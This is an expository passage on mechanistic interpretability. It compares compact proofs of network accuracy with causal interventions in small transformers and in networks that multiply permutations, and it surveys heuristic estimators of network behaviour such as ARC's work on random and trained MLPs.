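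The correctness of the explanation is an inference, and only a proof that is both short and tight supports it. The verifier's 2 million operations are too few to examine most combinations of numbers. If the network didn't treat numbers far below the largest in much the same way, the worst case would lower the bound so much that a guarantee of 70% would be very hard to reach. The result therefore supports the claim that attention favours larger numbers.

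The inference applies only to the parts of the explanation that the proof uses. The cubic proof's bound of 95.3% is excellent, but it is little evidence that the network attends more to larger numbers, because the proof doesn't use that claim. Gross and colleagues remark that their proofs contain little about what the model is doing until they replace the attention table with a simple pattern. That step comes closer to the claim about larger numbers, but it still doesn't need the observation that the pattern rises steadily with the size of the number. An automated search for short proofs might therefore never produce one that includes this observation.

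Under-specified hypotheses pass this test but make the proof longer. The single-node hypothesis "this outputs the right label" requires a brute-force proof, which gives a perfect bound but leaves $2^{30}$ dimensions unexplained. The OV circuit is a less extreme case. Its explanation, "it copies the number it attends to", is the least detailed in the proof and leaves out how the weights do the copying. Gross and colleagues could not find a low-compute bound for this part that avoided multiplying out its matrices, which they attribute partly to not understanding how the copying works.

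Pessimal ablation is harsher on wrong intermediate variables than sampling is. The first hypothesis about the bracket network, for example, missed that the two counting heads also depend on the first bracket. A proof that treats all strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets alike would have to allow for the signal that these heads produce on a string such as )()(. If that signal makes the network answer "unbalanced", the proof can't guarantee the right answer for any balanced string, however rare strings like )()( are in the data. The researcher would then have to treat strings that start with a closing bracket separately, which amounts to correcting the explanation.

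Two explanations can still lead to equally short and tight proofs. If they differ in a quantity that takes the same value on every input in $\mathcal{D}$, or in a step that neither proof relies on, the bound can't distinguish them.

### Why a poor bound is weak evidence against an explanation

A loose bound can come from a false explanation or from a clumsy proof based on a true one. In the sub-cubic proof, omitting one algebraic trick lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 0.702 to 0.349, even though the explanation of the network and the rounded numbers of operations and unexplained dimensions stay the same.

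The trick concerns sums whose parts share a variable. Suppose a verifier needs the smallest value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ but can't afford to try every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$. The simplest solution is to minimise each part separately:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y) + g(y,z)] \;\geq\; \min_{x,y} f(x,y) + \min_{y,z} g(y,z).$$

This is sound, but it lets $y$ take different values in the two parts. If $f$ is simply $y$, $g$ is $-y$, and $y$ runs from 0 to 10, the true minimum is 0, while the separate minima are 0 and −10. The bound of −10 describes an impossible situation in which $y$ is 0 and 10 at once. The "mean+diff" trick averages $f$ over $x$, moves this average into the second part, and leaves only the deviations in the first:

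$$\min_{x,y}\,\big[f(x,y) - \bar{f}(y)\big] + \min_{y,z}\,\big[\bar{f}(y) + g(y,z)\big].$$

In the example, the deviations are zero and the second part is $y - y$, so the bound is exactly 0.

The trick is sound for any functions, but it helps only if $f$ varies little with $x$. That is arguably a fact about the network, so the better proof uses slightly more understanding. But this fact has no bearing on whether the network attends to larger numbers and copies them, and a reader who judged that explanation by the figure of 0.349 would have been misled.

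The direct path is a more extreme example. It makes almost no difference to the network's answers, and one of the proofs approximates it by a simple pattern and bounds the remainder. The guaranteed accuracy is 0.633 with a careful bound on the remainder, but only about 0.000003, or some 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, with a cruder bound based only on singular values. A researcher who tried only the cruder bound would get a vacuous result even though the explanation is largely right.

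A good bound is more informative than a bad one. When a bound is poor, the researcher can check which step of the proof loses the most. In the mainline network, for example, relying on the gaps alone loses about 6.9% of the sequences. Loss recovery doesn't break down its losses by step. Some of the loss in a bound may be unavoidable, because small errors compound when a proof has to assume the worst about several components at once.

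### Inputs outside the stated distribution

For Max-of-4, the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ covers every valid input sequence with equal weight. The verifier counts the network's successes group by group, so the same computation with different group weights gives a bound for any other distribution over these sequences, including one an adversary chooses.

The new bound may be much worse than the old one. If someone selects only sequences whose two largest numbers are next to each other, many may fall into groups that count as errors in the sub-cubic proof, even though the network usually gets them right. The guaranteed accuracy can therefore drop from 70% on average to 0% on a subset.

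Most tasks have no such complete list of inputs. A proof about the graph that checks whether 1/x0 < 1/x1 could establish perfect accuracy on the digits from 1 to 9 while relying on the hypothesis that the graph checks whether x0 > x1. Like loss recovery and IIA, the proof would not reveal that this hypothesis can fail when inputs include negative numbers. To cover negative numbers, the researcher would have to include them in $\mathcal{D}$ and specify the correct answers. Specifying correct answers is easy for arithmetic but much harder for a language model, because few of its tasks have a formal definition of a correct answer.

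The theorem also concerns only the network's accuracy, and the verifier does not explain the errors. Replacing minima with maxima can give upper bounds, which could show that a network must fail on certain inputs, but Gross and colleagues didn't pursue them. A guarantee can also concern a circuit's agreement with the full network instead of accuracy. For example, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* for circuits that provably agree with the network throughout a continuous region of inputs.

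### Compact proofs and explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have long asked which properties make one explanation preferable to another when both fit the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect such properties, which they call explanatory virtues, and use them to compare four interpretability methods. They conclude that compact proofs are a promising approach because they take many of the virtues into account. (Jaburi also wrote up one of the proofs in the 2024 paper, so this is not a wholly independent assessment.)

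Proof length is a natural measure of simplicity, a virtue that Ayonrinde and Jaburi find many current methods neglect. Tightness, the share of a network's performance that a proof guarantees, plays a role similar to accuracy, but they define accuracy differently, as the probability of the observed data given the explanation.

Another virtue is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is easy to vary if its author can patch it whenever a new observation contradicts it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formalise this with the function

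$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures the complexity of the explanation $E$. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this value. Compact proofs involve a similar trade-off. A researcher can always raise the bound by having the verifier check some difficult sequences one at a time, but every such exception adds operations to the proof.

They also give special weight to fruitfulness, an explanation's success on data that were not available when someone proposed it, including data from a different distribution. A compact proof doesn't measure this, because its bound applies to inputs that the researcher specified in advance. An explanation that produces an excellent bound on those inputs may still make bad predictions on others.

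### Later proofs, and an attempt to automate them

Later work has applied the method to other small networks. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a 2026 study discussed below, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) showed that, for networks that multiply elements of a group, a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound at the same proof length. This is closer to the comparison that the 2024 experiment lacked. Yip and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to a network that does modular addition and, unlike the Max-of-4 transformers, contains an MLP.

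In all of these cases, people wrote the proof by hand for a particular network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle to extending the method to larger models and outlines a possible solution. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct the activations of many layers from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If a general recipe could turn any crosscoder into a proof, researchers would only have to train a crosscoder for each new network.

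The recipe bounds how far the crosscoder's reconstruction can differ from the network's activations at each layer. In an MLP layer, it treats the strongest feature as the only one acting on each neuron and counts the influence of all the others as error. The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for a full model. The study worked mainly with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The study's ordinary crosscoders fitted the recipe badly because the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature strength at a typical neuron.

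Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training concentrated more of the strength at each neuron in one feature. In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the loss that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. These percentages measure loss recovery when the other features are set to zero, and they don't guarantee anything about the model's accuracy.

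## Three explanations of group multiplication, tested by interventions and by proofs

Three teams studied nearly identical networks that multiply elements of a group, and they arrived at three competing explanations. One explanation passed every causal intervention that its proponents tried, but when a later team built a compact proof on it, the proof guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0%.

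### The task and the network

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Most of the experiments use $S_5$, the group of all 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of the numbers 1 to 5. The product $xy$ means applying $y$ first, then $x$, so if $y$ sends 5 to 2 and $x$ sends 2 to 1, then $xy$ sends 5 to 1.

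The network receives $x$ and $y$ and has to pick their product from the 120 candidates. There are 14,400 pairs, and training uses about 40% of them. The network memorises these pairs first and only much later gets the others right, a delay known as grokking. It has a single hidden layer, usually with 128 neurons, and gives each candidate $z$ the score

$$f(z \mid x,y) = c(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{128} u_i(z)\,\text{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big].$$

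Here $l_i$ and $r_i$ are tables with one number for each group element, and ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output weight $u_i(z)$ sets how much neuron $i$ raises or lowers the score of the answer $z$, and the bias $c(z)$ does not depend on the input. The puzzle is how adding two numbers, applying ReLU and taking a weighted sum over neurons can multiply permutations.

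### Matrix representations

A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it contains no smaller representation. The simplest useful one for $S_5$ is the sign, a single number that is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The standard representation uses four-by-four matrices.

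Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with such matrices. Writing $\rho(x)$ for the matrix of $x$, their algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(xy)$.
3. Score each candidate $z$ by the trace of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

If $z$ is the right answer, the matrix in the last step is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the standard representation, the right answer scores 4 and no other candidate scores more than 2.

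The evidence looked good. The network's tables used only 17 of 120 possible independent dimensions, with 16 for the entries of a four-by-four matrix and one for the sign. The predicted traces accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced hidden neurons with the matrix entries the algorithm predicts, the loss fell by 70%, which is slightly more than 100% on the loss recovery scale.

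But the account doesn't explain how the network multiplies the matrices in the second step. Multiplying matrices requires products of their entries, while a hidden neuron adds two numbers and clips the sum at zero. Among the neurons devoted to the standard representation, the entries of $\rho(xy)$ accounted for only 11% of the variance, while those of $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ together accounted for 77%. Chughtai and colleagues showed that only the $\rho(xy)$ component mattered for the loss, but not how the ReLUs produce it.

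### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They noticed that most neurons take only a few distinct values, which correspond to the cosets of a subgroup.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. For example, the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that leave 5 where it is form a subgroup. Multiplying all its members on the left by one fixed permutation gives a left coset, which consists of the 24 permutations that send 5 to a particular number. Multiplying on the right gives a right coset. For the subgroup that fixes 1, each right coset consists of the permutations that send a particular number to 1.

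Their worked example is a neuron with the following values:

| $k$ | Left value if $x$ sends $k$ to 1 | Right value if $y$ sends 5 to $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If $y$ sends 5 to 2 and $x$ sends 2 to 1, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron outputs zero. The same happens for every $k$, so the sum is zero exactly when $xy$ sends 5 to 1. If $y$ sends 5 to 4 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron's output is positive, which means that $xy$ does not send 5 to 1. A negative sum means the same, but the ReLU sets it to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of numbers, are enough to identify any permutation.

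Stander and colleagues checked 128 networks trained on $S_5$. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that did not concentrate on cosets left the accuracy unchanged. They also showed that a network that counts shared cosets would produce the correlation between the outputs and the traces that had supported the matrix account.

The coset account leaves much of the network's arithmetic unexplained. If the left values were 4, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −4, and the right values were their negatives, the sum would still be zero for the correct products. But it would also be close to zero for many incorrect ones, so the neuron would be nearly useless. The account doesn't explain why the network learns more useful values. It requires the output weights to be lower inside the coset than outside but doesn't specify by how much, and it omits the bias.

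### Vectors that the matrices permute

Wilson Wu (not the Wu of the Alpaca study), Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that connects the two accounts. The matrices of a representation usually move a vector to many different places, but for some small sets of vectors, every matrix only shuffles the vectors within the set. In the standard representation of $S_5$, five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions form such a set. For the permutations of four objects, the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron.

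Call the five vectors $b_1$ to $b_5$. According to Wu and colleagues, the network has a neuron, or several that add up to one, for each of the 25 pairs $(b_i, b_j)$. Up to scaling, its weights are

$$l(x) = b_i^\top\rho(x)\,a, \qquad r(y) = -a^\top\rho(y)\,b_j, \qquad u(z) = -b_i^\top\rho(z)\,b_j,$$

where $a$ is one vector that all 25 neurons share.

The formulas become simpler if we write $a_k$ for the product of $a$ with $b_k$. Since the matrices only shuffle the five vectors, the left value is $a_k$ for whichever $k$ the permutation $x$ sends to $i$, and the right value is $-a_k$ for whichever $k$ the permutation $y$ sends $j$ to. With $i = 1$, $j = 5$ and the five numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, this is exactly the neuron in the table. The new claims are that all 25 neurons use the same five numbers and that the output weights follow from the same vectors. Adding up the votes then gives

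$$f(z \mid x,y) = C - \sum_{k=1}^{5}\text{ReLU}\big[a_{w(k)} - a_k\big], \qquad w = x^{-1}zy^{-1},$$

with a constant $C$ that is the same for every input and every candidate.

If $z$ is the right answer, $w$ leaves all five numbers in place and the network subtracts nothing. For any other $z$, $w$ sends some $k$ to a number with a larger $a$, provided the five values of $a$ differ, so the score drops. With the values in the table, the closest wrong answer scores 2 points lower. The formula depends on $x$, $y$ and $z$ only through $w$, a property called bi-equivariance, so this lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs. Bi-equivariance also makes the later proof short. Separately, a few neurons track the sign.

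Wu and colleagues prove that a single neuron's table has the form given by the new account exactly when it is built from the entries of one irreducible representation and is constant on the cosets of a subgroup. The two earlier teams had each described one of these conditions correctly, so for single neurons the new account adds nothing to the older two combined. Neither earlier team had a precise account of how the neurons work together.

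The new account also explains a puzzling result from 2023. $S_5$ has two irreducible representations with four-by-four matrices, standard and sign-standard, and networks learn the standard one far more often. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices permute has five members for standard and ten for sign-standard, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for standard and 100 for sign-standard.

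### Interventions that succeed without cosets

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with causal interventions as well as observations, and the results matched their predictions. They expected the network to fail when they swapped the left and right tables, because the two encode different cosets. Reversing the signs of both tables should do no harm, because sums of zero stay at zero, but reversing only one should ruin the cancellation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, since a neuron could then also use negative sums. Noise that pushes sums upwards should hurt more than noise that pushes them downwards, because it activates neurons that should be inactive.

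Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. A subgroup's size must divide its group's size, and 53 is prime, so the only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone. That leaves no useful cosets to detect, so the coset account can't be true of these networks.

| Intervention | Accuracy, $S_5$ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
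|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap left and right tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the right sign only | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Weak noise, mean 0 | 99.99% | 99.51% |
| Strong noise, mean 0 | 97.8% | 76.90% |
| Strong noise, mean +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Strong noise, mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

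The results all go in the same direction. They differ in size, partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for fewer steps, but the coset account had predicted only the directions. Using the absolute value also lowered the loss, from 0.0711 to 0.0045 for addition and from about 0.000002 to nearly zero for $S_5$.

Most of these outcomes can be explained without cosets. Multiplication in $S_5$ depends on the order of the inputs, so swapping the tables should break any algorithm that solves the task. The permuted-vector account also explains the effect of the absolute value, which Stander and colleagues had cited as something the matrix account couldn't explain. ReLU of a number $t$ equals $(t + |t|)/2$, and in the 25-neuron circuit the contributions of the $t/2$ terms to the output scores add up to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles the output scores,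 which lowers the loss of a network that is already right.

Sets resembling cosets may exist even modulo 53. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) define approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbouring numbers after one reorders the circle to suit a neuron's frequency. They found that neurons fire on such sets for both prime and composite moduli, which makes it less surprising that the interventions gave similar results in both groups. But the interventions did not distinguish approximate cosets from sets on which a neuron takes one exact value, which is a much stricter condition.

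Stander's interventions are also much coarser than a test of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which checks the network's answer after each individual swap. They change the network in the same way for all inputs and compare its average accuracy with a prediction, such as that accuracy should fall. Even the swap of the two tables uses nothing from a second input.

An IIA test would have needed a more specific hypothesis. For example, a researcher could replace the activations that record where $y$ sends 5 with those from another input. The activations might then represent $y$ as sending two numbers to the same place, which no permutation does, so the coset account would have to include a prediction of the network's output when its information is contradictory. For addition modulo 53, the researcher couldn't run the test because there is no coset variable to align with the activations.

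### The verifier in four steps

Wu and colleagues then turned the coset account and their own into compact proofs. The matrix account has no verifier in this comparison, and without a description of what the ReLUs do it is hard to see how to build one. Each verifier receives the weights and a list that labels every neuron, for instance with its subgroup or with its vectors. It works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
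2. For each pair $x, y$, find a lower bound on the idealised network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
3. Find an upper bound on how much of this lead the differences between the real and the idealised network could remove.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this distance.

If the idealised network gives the right answer a lead of 10 points, and the differences can remove at most 4, the real network must also be right. In symbols, with $\tilde f$ for the idealised network's scores, a pair counts if

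$$\tilde f(xy) - \max_{z\neq xy}\tilde f(z) \;>\; \max_{z\neq xy}\big|\tilde f(z)-f(z)\big| + \tilde f(xy)-f(xy).$$

The verifier is sound whatever the labels are, because bad labels only produce an idealised network that is inaccurate or far from the real one.

Brute force computes 120 scores from 128 neurons for each of the 14,400 pairs, about 220 million multiplications. To beat it, a verifier has to avoid working out all 120 scores for every pair. For the distance, both verifiers use an inequality. Let $h$ be the list of 128 hidden activations and $u_z$ the list of output weights for the answer $z$, with tildes for the idealised versions. Then

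$$|f(z)-\tilde f(z)| \le \max_z\|u_z-\tilde u_z\|\,\|h\| + \max_z\|\tilde u_z\|\,\|h-\tilde h\| + \max_z|c(z)-\tilde c(z)|.$$

The maxima are the same for all pairs, so the verifier computes them once. The drawback is that it assumes the errors of all the neurons combine in the worst possible way.

The permuted-vector account has a large advantage for the margin, because its idealised network has the same margin on every pair and the verifier only has to run it on one. The coset account doesn't allow this shortcut. Its verifier averages each neuron's values over the cosets, but the account doesn't specify how strongly the neurons fire when the product lies outside their coset. To stay sound, the verifier uses the smallest total activation that occurs for any such pair.

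### Results on 100 networks

The test covered 100 networks trained on $S_5$ from different random starting points.

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Permuted vectors, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Permuted vectors, the 55 networks that fit | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The coset verifier found positive margins, but the possible distance between the networks was always much larger. Wu and colleagues suspected that the bias was partly responsible, since it is large in practice and the coset account leaves it out. They then trained more networks without a bias, but the bounds were still vacuous.

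The permuted-vector verifier averaged 50.4% because it guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found by inspection that the explanation doesn't hold in 45 networks, for one of two reasons.

In some networks, the vector $a$ differs between neurons. One neuron might have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and another five different values, so their contributions no longer add up to a score that depends only on $w$. A good margin on one pair then doesn't guarantee a good margin on the others. These networks also have higher losses and larger weights than those with a constant $a$, which suggests that training got stuck at a worse solution.

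In others, some of the pairs $(b_i, b_j)$ have no neuron, so the sum over all 25 pairs is incomplete and the symmetry again fails. Wu and colleagues speculate that the network approximates the full sum from a sample of its terms, as in numerical integration. These gaps are more common in other groups. Counting both kinds of deviation, the explanation failed for 48% of the networks trained on the permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five.

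The 0.75 seconds covers only the verifier. An automated search produces the list of labels beforehand, and one of its steps is unreliable, so Wu and colleagues ran the search several times for each network and kept the list with the best accuracy bound. Keeping the best one is legitimate because each bound is valid on its own. They also tried to bound the loss, but got no meaningful bound.

### How far the case supports an asymmetry

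Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions and proofs have opposite strengths. A failed intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation, while a passed one is weak evidence for it. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a vacuous one is weak evidence against it. (Gross, who led the work on Max-of-4, is one of the co-authors, so the comparison comes from people who favour proofs.)

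The case directly supports the claim about passed interventions, since every intervention also succeeded where there were no cosets. But these particular interventions tested only rough predictions about averages, so an IIA of 99% over many informative pairs need not be equally weak evidence. The case includes no failed interventions, so the claim about them rests on the general argument that a false prediction refutes the hypothesis behind it. With IIA, however, the alignment may be wrong instead of the hypothesis.

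The coset account shows why a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. Its central observation was correct, since all the networks in the study had neurons that concentrate on cosets, yet its bound was 0% every time. The bound depends on how someone translates an informal explanation into a verifier. Wu and colleagues, who had a rival explanation, did the translating here, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary.

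Vacuous bounds were much more informative when the verifier stayed the same and only the network changed. The 55 networks that fit the explanation had an average bound of 91.7%. The average for all 100 was 50.4%, which is 55% of 91.7%, so the other 45 must have had bounds of almost exactly zero. A weakness in the verifier can't be the whole reason, because the same verifier did well on the other 55. In this comparison, a bound of 0% reliably indicated that the network differed from the explanation in some way, and it led the team to two deviations they had not known about.

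The tight bounds are harder to assess, but they show that the idealised network accounts for the real one's correct answers, which neither older explanation had achieved. Comparing losses would not have separated the accounts as clearly, because both could lower the loss. The idealised version had a lower loss than the original in the networks that fit, and Chughtai and colleagues had also lowered the loss by substituting the matrix account's predictions.

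Still, the proof is only about three times faster than brute force, so it requires less understanding of the network than a proof a million times faster would. The advantage should grow with the size of the group, because brute force scales with the cube of the number of elements and the verifier with the square. A tight bound also doesn't refute the older accounts. The neurons of the idealised network are constant on cosets and consist of matrix entries, so the proof supports both observations but shows that they were incomplete.

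### Later work on these networks

Later research has mostly studied why training leads to these representations. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives the order in which networks learn a group's Fourier features, which generalise the waves used in modular addition, and finds that they learn the most important ones first. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines whether networks discover the irreducible representations of any finite group.

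Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used the same setup as Stander and colleagues. They treat the dispute as settled because, they say, the 2024 account reconciles the earlier ones. When they confined the network's tables during training to the 16 dimensions of a four-by-four representation, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 steps to 150. When they instead removed every representation that can tell all the permutations apart, the network never generalised. It got 149 of 8,640 test pairs right, about one in 60, which matches the ceiling they had calculated, since the sign alone can't distinguish the 60 even permutations from one another.

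These experiments are good evidence that the network needs a complete representation of this kind, but they don't favour matrices over cosets. A basis built from only some of the cosets failed, while the full coset construction, which contains the whole representation, was as fast as the representation. The experiments did not test how the ReLUs combine the two inputs.

In all 20 of Jeong and colleagues' unrestricted runs, the network learned the standard representation rather than sign-standard, which has the same dimension. They say they don't know why, but the neuron counts from 2024, 25 against 100, are a plausible reason. When they started training with the tables tilted slightly towards sign-standard, with 18% of the tables' squared size in its 16 dimensions compared with 13% by chance, the network learned sign-standard instead in all ten runs.

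## Formal guarantees for networks where accuracy proofs fail

The networks with useful accuracy proofs are tiny. Those that multiply permutations have 128 hidden neurons, whereas GPT-2 small has about 37,000 in its MLP layers alone. A compact proof has to assume the worst case for every component it leaves unexplained, and each of these assumptions loosens the bound on accuracy further.

### How small errors add up

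Suppose an explanation accounts for a network's output apart from 10,000 small errors. Each error raises or lowers the right answer's lead over the best wrong one by 0.001. If they all lower it, the lead shrinks by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If they are independent and equally likely to raise or lower it, most of them cancel out, and the lead typically changes by about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1.

If the lead is 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that independent errors have less than a one in $10^{21}$ chance of erasing it, so the right answer is safe in practice. But a proof that uses only the size of each error must subtract their worst-case total, 10, from the lead, so it can't guarantee the right answer.

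The proof can't rely on that tiny probability, because the errors aren't random. The weights determine them for every input, and training may have aligned them. A verifier could add up the actual errors on each input, but that amounts to running the network.

The problem grows with the network because the worst-case total is proportional to the number of errors, while the typical total is proportional to the square root of that number. If each error is 0.001, the worst-case total reaches 1 with a thousand errors, but the typical total reaches 1 only with a million.

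Errors also compound when one part of a network feeds another. In the Max-of-4 transformers, the attention table is a product of several weight matrices. Gross and colleagues still got a useful bound when they replaced the finished table with a single pattern, but the bound became trivial when they approximated each matrix separately to avoid multiplying them.

Errors compound when approximated matrices are multiplied. Multiplying out a product of four gives one term without errors and 15 terms with at least one. If each error can be a tenth as large as its matrix, the error in the product can reach 1.1⁴ − 1, or 46%. In practice many of these terms would offset each other, but the errors in Max-of-4 had no visible structure that could be used to prove it. The crosscoder recipe had a similar problem in full models.

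### Presuming independence

One alternative is to give up certainty and use a heuristic estimator, which takes a network's weights, and possibly an explanation of them, and returns a best guess about the network's average behaviour. It treats quantities as independent unless there is a reason not to. For the 10,000 errors, it would estimate a total of around 0.1 and predict that the network answers correctly.

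The guess can be badly wrong if the presumption is false. If every pair of errors had a correlation of just 0.01, the typical total would be about 1 instead of 0.1, as large as the lead. Unlike a sound verifier, which never overestimates a network's accuracy, a heuristic estimator can err in either direction, so its result guarantees nothing about an individual network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, develops such estimators and in 2025 began to measure them against random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case in which knowledge of a network's structure helps. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a flag is $10^{-18}$. Estimating this directly by sampling would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs, while estimating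 the three separate probabilities would take about 3 million. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation always lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a context that sets the question. The estimator $G$ also receives an explanation $\pi$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and has to satisfy

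$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, and the estimator may take no longer than those runs, up to a constant factor. The context is included because the explanation could otherwise just contain the average. Listing an answer for every context would make the explanation too long, since ARC requires it to be about as short as the weights.

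ARC also wants the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator should deduce its answer from the network's structure. Suppose a crude argument suggests that a network with $2^n$ possible inputs outputs 0 on average, but the estimator runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, because it has no structural evidence that the other inputs also give 1.

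Unlike a compact proof, ARC's estimator has no protection against a false explanation and may have to use explanations that haven't been verified. For instance, training might try many sets of weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. An algorithm that tracked the training could report this but couldn't give a short proof of it. ARC thinks that making explanations checkable would multiply the computing time by the number of parameters, which it doesn't expect to be feasible. Any guarantee would instead apply to the average error over many training runs.

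### Random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, met this standard for networks that have not been trained at all. Their estimator passes a description of the activations' distribution through an MLP instead of passing inputs through it:

1. Start with the distribution of the inputs, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1.
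2. At each weight matrix, work out the means, variances and covariances of the weighted sums.
3. At each ReLU, work out the same quantities for the outputs, treating the sums as nearly normal.
4. Continue to the last layer and return the estimated mean of the output.

With the usual random weights, for example, the weighted sum in a first-layer neuron has a variance of about 2. The average of a mean-zero normal variable after ReLU is its standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, so we can calculate the neuron's average output, about 1.41/2.51 = 0.56, without running the network on any input.

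In later layers, sums of ReLU outputs aren't exactly normal, so the estimator tracks cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The estimator keeps cumulants up to some order $K$ and presumes independence by treating nearly all higher ones as zero.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, their best version needs time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a small enough tolerance. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version with $K = 4$ did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations,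 and the unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues made the output 1 if a final value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then estimated how often it would be 1. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, they estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. That many random samples would usually include no such event.

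Depth is still an obstacle. In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd ran a contest for better estimators. Their example network had eight hidden layers of width 256, and the budget was enough for about 32,000 ordinary runs. The blogger jamesrahenry wrote in *predicting a network without running* that sampling was still the leading approach in the contest's first phase.

Training is the larger obstacle. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method works because high-order departures from a normal distribution are small in a random network. Training can make some of these departures important, and the estimator would then need an explanation that identifies which ones.

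### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* describes attempts to estimate the accuracy of small networks from their weights. The networks are trained to read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

| Parameters | Length of list | True accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
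| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

The smallest network has to find the lower of two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The difference between its two output scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with different positive coefficients in each of six regions of the plane. In four regions, comparing $a_0$ with $a_1$ is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only in a thin wedge where the numbers are almost equal. The wedge covers about $1/(2\pi \times 2{,}048)$ of the plane, which gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

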